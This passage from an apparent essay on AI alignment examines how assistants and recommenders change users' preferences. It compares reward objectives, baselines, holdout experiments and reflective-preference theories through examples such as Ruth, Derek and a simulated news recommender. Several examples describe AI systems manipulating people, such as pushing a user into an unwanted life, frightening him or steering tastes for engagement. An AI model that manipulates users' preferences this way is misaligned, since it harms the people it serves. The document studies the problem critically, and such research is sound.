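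Both preferences came from an AI, so their origin alone can't explain why Nina's is more worrying. Omar can still grow tired of opera, or decide that it was never worth the price of the tickets. Nina may have lost the ability to reconsider her reliance on the AI. If she could spend a week without it and come back with opinions of her own, including some about the AI, her contentment would count for much more. Her condition before she relied on it would also matter. If illness had left her unable to follow a film or a news story, and the AI's answers gave her something to agree or disagree with, relying on it might have restored some of her judgment.

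## Can alignment be anchored to what people would want without the AI?

If Nina spent a week without her AI and was still happy to let it form her opinions, her contentment would count for more. Several proposals similarly would have an assistant serve a person's counterfactual preferences, meaning what she would want had the AI not influenced her, so that it would no longer have an incentive to change what she wants. Nobody can observe these preferences directly. The simplest substitute is what she wanted before she started using the AI.

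### Serving the person as she was

Under initial reward, a person's standards at the start score everything that happens afterward. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the total is

Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1,

where θ₀ is her first cognitive state. Developers would come close to this if they learned what someone wants, froze the result as a reward model, and trained an assistant against it in long simulated conversations. Her later standards never enter the sum, so the assistant would seem to have no reason to change them.

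Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can still lead an AI to change them, as an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would then hate the life and rate it −10 at every step. Initial reward counts only the ratings Derek would give with his original ambition, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The assistant gets no credit for changing his preferences, but it changes them anyway because living as a poet makes him dislike the life he first wanted.

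After 100 steps as a poet, Derek's own ratings would total −1,000, but the best policy would be the same if they totaled −1,000,000. The assistant would keep pushing him to write however long he hated it and whatever reasons he gave for wanting to stop. This counts against the reply that Derek should write anyway because he never expected poetry to make him happy.

Optimizing initial reward can also keep people from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns what he wants. The policy that maximizes initial reward would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he lost interest. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a client who endorses his unhealthy habits of thought would encourage those habits, even if he was about to question them. Learning a new reward model every few months might not help, because a person whom the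 AI has kept from changing may ask for the same thing again.

The model from Tomašev and colleagues gives an idea of how large the drawback is. When Ruth's assistant kept learning about her, she stayed a fixed distance behind changing conditions. Under the same equations, if the assistant's picture of her never updates (λ = 0), she moves at only w/(α + w) times the speed at which conditions change. With w at 0.05 and α at 0.1, that is a third, so she falls further behind at every step. In practice she would probably give up on an assistant so out of date.

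### Serving the person she would have become

People change without AI too, and a second objective allows for this. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the standards the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. Since nobody knows exactly how she would have changed, it weights each possible set of standards by its probability:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

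Suppose that without an assistant, there is a 70% chance that Ruth would still want to write her own letters today and a 30% chance that she would prefer short, ready-made ones. The first Ruth would rate help with her own draft 8 and a finished letter 2. The second would rate them 3 and 9. The expected rating is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 for help with her draft and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 for a finished letter. The assistant should therefore help with her draft, even though the actual Ruth now asks for finished letters.

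This avoids freezing her at the start, but it doesn't help Derek. Without the AI he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so his natural standards are the same as his initial ones and the assistant pushes him just as hard. It also fails in the clickbait example. A user who never saw clickbait would not be disillusioned, and since only that user's standards count, the assistant can serve clickbait forever without penalty for the disillusionment it causes.

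Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter rule, which they call constrained real-time reward. The assistant serves the person's standards at each moment, but may use only policies that leave those standards as they would be if it did nothing. This rules out most of what makes an assistant useful. A cognitive state can include beliefs, so on a strict reading the assistant could not tell Ruth that her brother's train is late if the news would change how she rates her options. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should usually not count as a change in a person's reward function, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two in practice.

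### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence that nobody would object to. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes this test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total when the standards in θ score every step, and a cognitive state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts those that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of standards without being worse by another.

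In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes. The natural Bob scores each step that shows him the theories −100 and every other step 0. If a policy shows them at n steps on average, his total averages −100n, compared with 0 for inaction, so any policy with n above zero fails. The conspiracy theorist would much rather see the theories, but his approval can't make up for the natural Bob's objection. The AI trainer's nudges to exercise fail for the same reason.

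In other cases, ParetoUD gives the AI more freedom. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD would let the AI pick either career. It doesn't compare how strongly the different selves feel, which avoids a disputed assumption but gives the AI no basis for choosing between the two.

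Unanimous agreement can also fail to protect someone. In another example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than his daily goal. His goal is two units, so he drinks one. If an AI frightens him about dehydration until his goal rises to three, he drinks two. Every version of him thinks two units are better than one, so ParetoUD permits the AI to frighten him. But he rated his old life −1 per step and rates his new one −5, because he is now anxious and still short of his goal. The test compares outcomes under one fixed set of standards at a time, so it leaves out the harm done by changing his standards.

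The table shows the best policy under each objective in four of the examples. Where several policies tied, Carroll and colleagues listed the one they considered least desirable. In the clickbait example, which covers one or two steps, showing ordinary news counts as inaction.

| Objective | Conspiracy theories | Poetry | Clickbait | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Do nothing, or keep showing them if Bob starts as a believer | Push Derek to write | Show clickbait | Frighten the man |
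| Natural-shifts reward | Do nothing | Push Derek to write | Show clickbait | Frighten the man |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show news | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show news | Frighten the man |

ParetoUD would become harder to satisfy as AI became more persuasive. It takes into account the preferences of every self that the AI could create, including selves that the policy being evaluated would never produce. An assistant able to talk Ruth into almost anything could also turn her into someone who objected to almost anything, so ParetoUD would permit the assistant to do very little.

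### Penalizing change in a recommender

An earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), tried to put some of these ideas into practice. It proposed that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had chosen, and the model inferred the changing preferences behind those choices. They could then run a new recommender on simulated users and see how those users' preferences changed.

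They judged the result against two kinds of preferences that they considered fairly safe: those the users had at the start, and "natural" ones, which they approximated by what users would come to like if they saw random recommendations. Ideally, natural preferences would be those of someone who could examine all the available content for herself, but no such person exists to provide data. The penalized recommender was trained on the sum of three scores, with equal weights:

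r(current preferences) + r(initial preferences) + r(natural preferences)

Here r is how much a user with those preferences would engage with the items the actual user chose. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 simulated sequences of recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
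| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by drawing users toward tastes that made them more predictable. By users' original standards, their eventual choices had no value. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe standards, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily.

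Those figures come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. A company would not want to try manipulative recommenders on real people, so it would have to train on a model learned from past records. When the researchers did this, the sum of the three scores fell only from 16.05 to 15.52. This is encouraging, but the method still had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing people, so the results show that the penalty can work where that incentive exists, but not how much real recommenders change people.

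The random recommender has no obvious counterpart for an assistant. People can still get some use from random videos, but random sentences would be useless to someone asking about a tax form. A developer would need another way to estimate what Ruth would want without its assistant.

### Blocking reward that comes through the person

A penalty discourages change whatever its cause. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried instead to remove what an AI gains by changing people. They call part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective gives an AI credit for the effects of its actions, except those it produces by changing the delicate part.

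Their simplest example is a race to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the AI can shove the person into the river. An ordinary AI shoves the person and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the designer scores each action as if the person were still standing on the path. Shoving then gains nothing, so the AI takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the AI will take the short path, because the method doesn't require it to ignore changes that have already happened.

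For an assistant, the delicate part would be the user's preferences. The designer would estimate how those preferences would develop under some default behavior, and score the assistant as if they had developed that way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. They tried three estimates of the default: preferences that never change, preferences under random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests grow. All three slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

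People's interests still changed. Even random recommendations moved them somewhat, and accurate ones moved them faster by showing the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an AI with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They know of no way to prove stability in general, and they note that it would fail if the articles a user finds most interesting happened to be those that radicalize him.

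Derek's case is also a problem for path-specific objectives, which Carroll and colleagues classify as close to natural-shifts reward. If the calculation holds Derek's preferences fixed, he still wants to be a poet. The method is also hard to apply in practice, because beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't reveal the quantity it needs. To measure it, someone would have to observe a world in which the assistant wrote Ruth's letters for a year while her preferences developed as if it had not. A designer can simulate that world, but only by making assumptions about how Ruth works.

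Later work on language models has used similar reasoning for a different purpose. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models to ignore features that should not affect a score, such as an answer's length, and reports less sycophancy. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) compare a model's answer with the one it would give if nobody were pressing it, and use the difference to keep its answers steady. They also want the model to keep responding to evidence. A model trained only to resist pressure withstood new forms of it but almost stopped responding to evidence.

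Both methods protect what the model says, but not what the user comes to want. Less flattery would remove one source of influence on Ruth, but an honest assistant that wrote all her letters could still change what she wants. Yang and Yeung's result also suggests that shielding people from influence in general is risky, because a method that doesn't distinguish pressure from evidence will block good reasons too.

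### What counts as doing nothing?

All of these methods except initial reward need an inaction baseline. In a worked example, inaction is one of the available actions. For a real assistant, it could mean refusing a request, never having been released, or leaving the user to a search engine. Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues list studies that compared a recommender with a chronological feed, another recommender, random recommendations, or no platform.

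The choice of baseline can decide how much influence an assistant appears to have had. Ruth's assistant may have changed her a great deal compared with having no AI, but hardly at all compared with a rival's assistant that would also have written her letters. A company that chose its own baseline could report whichever figure looked better. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, as it is for most of what a general-purpose assistant does.

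A person without AI is still subject to other influences. Suppose a man's friends are drawing him into a conspiracy theory and an AI could talk him out of it, as AI did for some people in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Natural-shifts reward would score that conversation by the standards of the believer he would otherwise have become, who might find it insulting.

Kanwal and Tran instead want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that people's values stay coherent and grounded in fact, and people endorse the changes on reflection. This approach could justify the conversation, but it requires someone to judge which changes are good. An inaction baseline was appealing in large part because it seemed to avoid that judgment.

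### People change their answers anyway

Asking people the same questions before and after they use an assistant is not enough to measure its influence, because people's answers can change without one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants who were not given an assistant chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question.

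People were least consistent on the hardest choices, where each patient had several advantages. Some of the inconsistency was probably noise from tiredness or lapses of attention. But some people relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, and they may have been saving effort or working out what mattered to them. For the least consistent group, a model trained on one session's answers usually became worse at predicting later ones.

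If 15% of answers change without an assistant and 20% change with one, only the extra 5 percentage points are evidence of the assistant's influence. A developer can't know the first number without a comparison group. That group can show how much people like Ruth would have changed on average, but not how Ruth herself would have changed. Counterfactual preferences are therefore much more useful for measuring an assistant's effect on a population than for deciding what the assistant should give one person.

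### A shrinking comparison group

Finding people without AI is also getting harder. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Many people still use no assistant, but they may be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology than those who do, so a simple comparison would confuse these differences with the effects of AI. AI also affects people who don't use it. Ruth's brother may never have opened a chatbot, but he has been reading letters from one for a year, and they may have changed his idea of what a letter is.

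The problem is harder for people who grow up with assistants. A woman might have asked one for help with homework, quarrels and bedtime stories since she was five. Under initial reward, her assistant would serve the wishes she had at that age. Natural-shifts reward would require knowing what she would want if she had grown up without the AI, perhaps with different friends, interests and work. It isn't obvious why those preferences should override her actual ones, just as an adult raised in Toronto isn't bound by what she would have wanted had her parents moved to Osaka. Researchers could still compare groups of children to learn how assistants affect them, but this woman has no earlier adult preferences, formed independently of the AI, for her assistant to serve.

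### Records, pauses and holdouts

Four kinds of evidence could partly replace the missing baseline. The easiest to collect is a record from before someone adopted the AI. Ruth has years of letters she wrote herself, and a new user could answer a short questionnaire about what she hopes to keep doing on her own. Such records can show what changed, but not whether the AI caused the change. They also go out of date, and an assistant that treated them as instructions would be using initial reward. It would be safer to remind the user of what she once wanted and ask whether she still wants it.

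Researchers can also ask people to stop using the AI for a while, as economists have done with Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. This group ended up less politically polarized and somewhat happier than people who kept using Facebook, but knew less about the news. Afterward they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it, so their earlier demand had depended partly on continued use.

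A similar experiment could pay people to give up their assistants for a month and ask them before, during and after the break what they want from an assistant. If Ruth took part and went back to writing long letters, that would be some evidence that her contentment had depended on the assistant. If she didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because her new preference might be settled or a month might be too short for her skill to return. A pause shows how people recover from using AI, which may differ from what they would have been like if they had never used it. The people willing to stop for a modest payment may also be those who depend on AI least.

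A randomized holdout avoids the problem of recovery by starting earlier. When a company releases a feature such as long-term memory, it can withhold it from a small random group and compare that group with everyone else months later. The numbers are manageable for a large company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in some measure of people's values, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need

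2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people in each group.

If half of the holdout group got the same feature from a rival and it changed them in the same way, the difference between the groups would halve and the company would need about 25,000 people in each group, still a tiny share of a billion users. It would be harder for the company to measure values and not just usage, keep the experiment going long enough for slow changes to appear, and publish results that might embarrass it.

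A holdout also misses influence that spreads from person to person. If assistants made letters shorter, people in both groups would receive shorter letters and might adjust to them, so the comparison would show little difference. Randomizing whole schools or workplaces would capture more of this influence, but it would require many more people, and some pupils at schools without assistants would still read AI-written text.

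The last substitute is to question people when the AI isn't there. A developer could ask Ruth what she wants from a letter before she sees a draft, or have researchers interview her without the assistant. They should ask some questions twice to tell a change of mind from ordinary inconsistency. Questioning Ruth without the AI would avoid a weakness of standard RLHF, in which a persuasive draft can influence the rating she gives it. But it would not undo the effects of the past year. If Ruth has come to believe that busy people don't read long letters, she will say so in the interview too.

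## Can alignment be anchored to what people would want on reflection?

If Ruth learned that her brother reads every page of her letters twice, she might stop believing that busy people don't read long letters, and she might want to write them again. An assistant could therefore aim at her reflective preferences, meaning what she would want after careful, informed thought under good conditions. It would not have to work out how she would have turned out without AI.

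### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers first used this idea to explain what is good for a person. Someone who wants to drink from a glass may not know that it contains bleach, so her good seems to depend on what she would want if she were fully informed. But a fully informed person doesn't need the same things as an ordinary one. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 give the example of someone planning to see a film. She should look up the showing times, but her fully informed self wouldn't want to, because she would already know them. Several philosophers have therefore proposed ideal-adviser theories, which ask what the informed self would advise the actual person to want or do.

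In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what she would want her actual self to want if she knew herself and her situation fully and vividly and reasoned without error. David Lewis held that something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as we could. Michael Smith held that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances, and that this version's desires must form a coherent whole.

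In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is for B. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated selves broadly shared.

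People's wishes about their own character matter because better information alone might not change a bad desire. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists perfect self-knowledge and better self-control instead of the wish to be a better person.

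The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed starting from the many partial and conflicting preferences a person already has, and using her preferences about those preferences to help settle the conflicts. If Ruth enjoys ready-made letters but wishes she didn't, that wish would count against the letters.

| Proposal | What it improves | What it then asks |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Information, reasoning | What would she want her actual self to want? |
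| Lewis | Imagination | What would she want to want? |
| Smith | Information, reasoning, coherence | What would she want her actual self to do? |
| Yudkowsky | Information, thinking time, character, shared development | What would humanity's improved selves agree on? |
| Armstrong | Coherence | What is left once her preferences about preferences have settled the conflicts? |

These improvements can lead to different answers. More information would correct Ruth's belief about her brother, while more coherence might only change her remaining wish to write so that it fits her new habits.

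### Which improved self should the assistant follow?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many fully informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. Ruth as she was last year and Ruth as she is today could both learn every relevant fact and still disagree about whether writing a letter should take some effort.

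Sobel also doubted that any single adviser could compare very different lives. Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a completely different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the procedure might drive the adviser insane. An adviser used to perfect knowledge might also think an ordinary life so limited that the person living it would be better off dead.

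Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI could simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. This would let an assistant combine conflicting advice without anyone having to live several lives and forget them. However, someone must decide which versions to include. Changing how many come from before Ruth's year with the assistant and how many from after it could reverse the vote.

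In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questioned whether people must live a life to judge it correctly. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give it to him. He would rather have his current values judge his possible futures. That would protect Ruth if the assistant had asked what she valued at the start of the year, but by the end of the year it has helped form her current values.

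The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a different worry, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. To understand everything about a person's options, an adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and so may care about things that she does not. A tactless man's adviser would have to feel the hurt he causes his friends, but if he lacks that empathy, he may not care about the adviser's wishes. Rosati also argued that an adviser able to appreciate both a sensitive life and an insensitive one from the inside would have no personality of its own on which to base a choice between them.

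Norlin replies that these arguments count only against theories that require complete information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, or if she were calm and had the information available to her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related objection by counting a person's ideals among the things that already motivate her, so that an adviser's judgment can draw on the kind of person she hopes to be. Both replies make the adviser more like the actual person, but that includes any ways a year of relying on AI has changed her ideals.

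*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) describes Greenie, who wants a happy, meaningful life and strongly wants to protect the environment. One fully informed version of her is a mild-mannered marine biologist and another is an eco-terrorist, and each finds the other repulsive. Horne concludes that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to trust. This respects her freedom, but it leaves the choice to the self that reflection was supposed to correct. Ruth, for example, would probably choose the ideal self who shares her new taste for short letters.

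### The order of reflection and who sets its conditions

Even one person might reach different conclusions from the same facts, depending on which she encounters first. Suppose Ruth's wish to write her own letters stands at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Rereading her brother's old letters pulls her toward 10, and spending a free evening with friends while the assistant writes pulls her toward 0. Whichever comes first moves her halfway there, and the other moves her a quarter of the way because she has begun to make up her mind. If she rereads the letters first, she goes to 7.5 and ends at about 5.6. If she has the free evening first, she goes to 2.5 and ends at about 4.4. The same two experiences leave her more inclined to write than when she began only if she rereads the letters first.

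An AI could simulate reflection in many orders and see whether the results agree. Yudkowsky called unpredictability in the result "spread" and contradictions among a person's wishes "muddle". When either is high, a young AI should leave the question open, ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess. The equivalent for a personal assistant would be to tell Ruth that the question is hers to settle and to keep both options available.

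Somebody must still choose the conditions of reflection. If a developer asks Ruth how she would like to reflect, her answer comes from her present self. To consult her ideal self instead, the developer must already have decided what makes that self ideal. Her approval of the procedure afterward isn't enough either, because a procedure that made her devoted to her assistant would probably win her approval too.

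Yudkowsky accepted that programmers must choose a starting procedure, but they could then use it to find out whether humanity wanted a better one. He didn't know whether different starting procedures would converge or settle on different final answers. He also warned that people are too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good", so a human helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to after hearing the explanation. This is a sensible limit for today's assistants too, because their predictions of what a person would want are fallible and their developers have interests of their own. Under this limit, an assistant could tell Ruth that her brother reads every page twice, but it could not refuse to write her a short letter because it predicted that a wiser Ruth would disapprove.

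### Human judgment in unfamiliar conditions

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that human values may be unreliable outside the conditions in which people formed them. A machine-learning system can do well on data like its training data but fail on unfamiliar data or on inputs designed to fool it. Dai sees no reason to assume that human values are free of these weaknesses. Even an AI that means well could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development can't keep up.

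Ideal reflection could lead people astray because its conditions are so unfamiliar. Nobody has ever known every relevant fact, thought a thousand times faster than usual or compared a hundred versions of her own life. A person in that position might understand more than anyone before her, or she might adopt a terrible idea because she couldn't refute it. This argument shows that extreme idealization is risky, but not how risky. People also have defenses that simple machine-learning systems lack, such as distrusting a clever argument for a monstrous conclusion or asking a friend for advice.

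One response is to learn what people value while they are safe, rested and in familiar surroundings. Their judgments would probably be more reliable, but we would learn little from them about the new choices that AI creates. Another response is to treat what people would want after extensive reflection mainly as a warning. Yudkowsky suggested that the extrapolated selves least like us should be able to stop an action more easily than demand one, though later in the same essay he was unsure whether this rule belonged in the AI's starting design. An assistant could apply the rule by pausing to ask Ruth a question when her request conflicts with what it predicts she would want on reflection.

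### Reflecting with the AI under suspicion

Philosophers' ideal advisers reason perfectly by definition, but the developer of Ruth's assistant must estimate her reflective preferences from what she says and does. Reflection is a skill, and she can offload it to the assistant like any other. If she asked whether she ought to mind that the words aren't hers, the assistant would choose the considerations, word them and perhaps suggest a verdict. Her answer could then look carefully considered even if she had done little of the thinking herself.

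Sharma and colleagues found that some people already ask Claude for moral verdicts. It is plausible that people who rely on AI become worse at reflecting alone, but this is unproven because the experiments on skill loss did not test it.

There is better evidence that the choice of AI can change the result of reflection. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, people who discussed moral dilemmas with different models reached different judgments, and over half of the difference remained two weeks later. The researchers designed the study to test influence, but a developer might collect considered judgments in a similar way. If the developer treated either group's answers as reflective preferences, it would partly be measuring its own model's outlook.

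Those models had instructions to argue from one moral theory, so an ordinary assistant might influence people less, though Ruth has also used hers for a year. Correcting her factual beliefs would not make her value effort as she once did. A fully informed version of today's Ruth might learn how the change happened and still prefer short letters.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change what people want and try to set limits on how. They call their approach Constructive Alignment because they think people construct preferences through experience, including the experience of being asked about them. They divide preferences into four layers. For Ruth these might be:

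- a short-term want, such as being finished with the letter tonight
- a practical goal, such as getting a letter to her brother this month
- a commitment tied to her identity, such as being a sister who keeps in touch
- an abstract value, such as caring for her family.

Their model tracks the state of the world x, the person's layered preferences θ and her beliefs b. At each step all three can change:

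(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here a is the AI's action, and m is the structure of the interaction, such as how the system presents options or asks for feedback. Separating them matters because designers and institutions choose m, while the AI's learned policy determines a. If Ruth's preferences drift because the approve button is larger than the edit button, retraining the model won't fix it.

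The AI tries to improve an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole course of events, τ, within limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. They take the term from Franklin and colleagues. Despite the name, these are rules about how a system may change a person, and Ruth need not hold them herself. There are five:

- **Inner coherence.** The layers should not conflict too much over time: Σ γᵗD_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh. D_coh measures the disagreement between layers in situation s, and γ can give later conflicts less weight.
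- **Reflective endorsement.** The person at the end should not be too dissatisfied with what happened: D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl, where θ_T is her final preference state.
- **Bounded influence.** Her expected preferences should stay close to those under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, then ΣΔ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The expected factual error in each belief that shapes her preferences should not increase from one step to the next.
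- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future. They give no formula for this one.

They leave open how to measure these quantities and where to set the limits, and describe the framework as a starting point. It improves on a single reward by making designers state which changes they would allow.

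### Does the final judgment repair or repeat the problem?

Reflective endorsement can catch harm that immediate ratings miss. For example, someone who sends a message that an AI wrote and later wishes she had used her own words would count as dissatisfied. But it evaluates the whole course of events using preferences that the AI may have shaped. Like final reward in Carroll and colleagues' framework, it evaluates Bob's conversion by the preferences he holds afterward. Ruth's case also passes easily, because she is content. The more completely an assistant wins someone over, the less likely this rule is to flag a problem.

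The other rules would have to make up for that, and inner coherence could make matters worse. Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of writing her own letter going by her short-term wants, but a 90% chance going by her values. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of Kanwal and Tran's suggested measures, puts the disagreement at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant could make writing easier to start, raising the short-term figure to 80%. Or it could persuade her that effort doesn't matter, lowering the figure for her values to 10%. Either change reduces the disagreement to 0.01. Kanwal and Tran describe adjusting practical goals to fit deeper commitments, but their formula also allows the deeper commitments to be changed instead.

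Epistemic integrity would help if the assistant's remark about busy people was false and someone could check it. The rule is designed to cover factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it wouldn't protect the value Ruth placed on effort. As written, it also has no baseline for separating the assistant's effect from other influences. If a friend misled Ruth while the assistant did nothing, her error would increase and the assistant would have broken the rule.

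Bounded influence comes closest to solving the problem, because it doesn't depend on Ruth's approval. Suppose she would have stayed at 10 without the assistant, and with it she moves half a point further away each month. Over a year, her monthly distances from 10 (0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 6) add up to 39. A tight enough budget would stop this drift. But a single one-point change that lasts 39 months also adds up to 39. Omar's lasting love of opera would therefore exceed any fixed budget if the developer counted for long enough, even if the AI had stopped influencing him years before.

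The formula has two other weaknesses. The limit δ_max is supposed to control how fast preferences change, but it caps their total distance from the baseline at each moment rather than how much that distance grows from month to month. The formula also compares average preferences, so if an assistant were equally likely to move someone from 5 to 0 or from 5 to 10, the average would still be 5 and the measured influence would be zero. Designers could fix both problems by changing the formula, but they would still need a baseline, and it is hard to define what would have happened otherwise. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could depend on the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational AI. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

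Empowerment would protect Ruth's ability to write unaided, at least early on, when the assistant is unsure what she wants. But that protection weakens as the assistant grows more confident. In the simple model of the loop from Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant's estimate ends up matching Ruth's preference exactly, partly because the assistant has pulled her preference toward its estimate. The assistant would then have the least reason under this rule to keep her options open.

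Kanwal and Tran mention that a system could require endorsement over a period, not only at the end. If the period began before Ruth relied on the assistant, her earlier self could object. That would be an improvement, but it would bring back the caution of ParetoUD, since an earlier self could also block changes that a person later has good reason to welcome.

### Collecting more considered judgments

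Nobody can observe what Ruth would want after ideal reflection, but developers can collect judgments that are somewhat better informed than an instant thumbs-up. In 2025, Liang and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which an evaluator sees a simulated outcome of following an AI's advice before rating the advice. A shopper would learn whether the recommended television had the feature she needed, so the assistant would gain less by giving her false hopes. In their tests on tasks such as shopping advice, this method worked better than training on immediate feedback.

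Rating an option after seeing its results can correct mistaken predictions about those results. In a made-up example, Ruth thinks that a short letter and a long one each have an 80% chance of pleasing her brother. She gives 10 points to a letter that pleases him and 2 to one that doesn't, and subtracts 1 point for the effort of a long letter. Before seeing his reaction, she would rate the short letter 8.4 and the long one 7.4. In fact, the short letter pleases him 30% of the time and the long one 90%. If she rated the letters after seeing his reaction, the long one would score higher, averaging 8.2 to the short one's 4.4.

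This works only because she still cares how her brother reacts. The simulation must also be accurate about what matters, but a simulated brother might be as polite about dull letters as the real one.

Developers could also ask people to think or talk before they rate an AI's responses. They could follow the example of the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced information, let them discuss the issue in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants are better informed by the second survey, but a change in their opinions doesn't prove that they have moved closer to what they would think under ideal conditions. The dispute over who sets the conditions also arises in practice here, because the organizers choose the briefing and the experts.

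Asking people to think more won't help much if they have no reason to make the effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rejected more of the AI's wrong advice when they received payment and immediate feedback. The questions had correct answers, so the researchers could tell that rejecting more of the advice was an improvement. For a question about values, a developer could randomly assign people to think it through alone, with a friend or with one of several AIs, then compare their conclusions and ask them again weeks later. If the answers agreed, the developer would have some reason to trust them. If the answers depended on which AI people had talked to, the developer would not yet have a considered judgment to train on.

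## Can an assistant be useful without making people dependent?

Nobody has settled whether Ruth's old preferences or her new ones should guide her assistant, and her answer on reflection may depend on which AI she reflects with. A developer could leave that question open and try to protect her ability to judge, so that she could notice when the assistant serves her badly, change her mind, and settle the question herself. This aim is also easier to test than the others, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can still do.

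### Hints instead of answers

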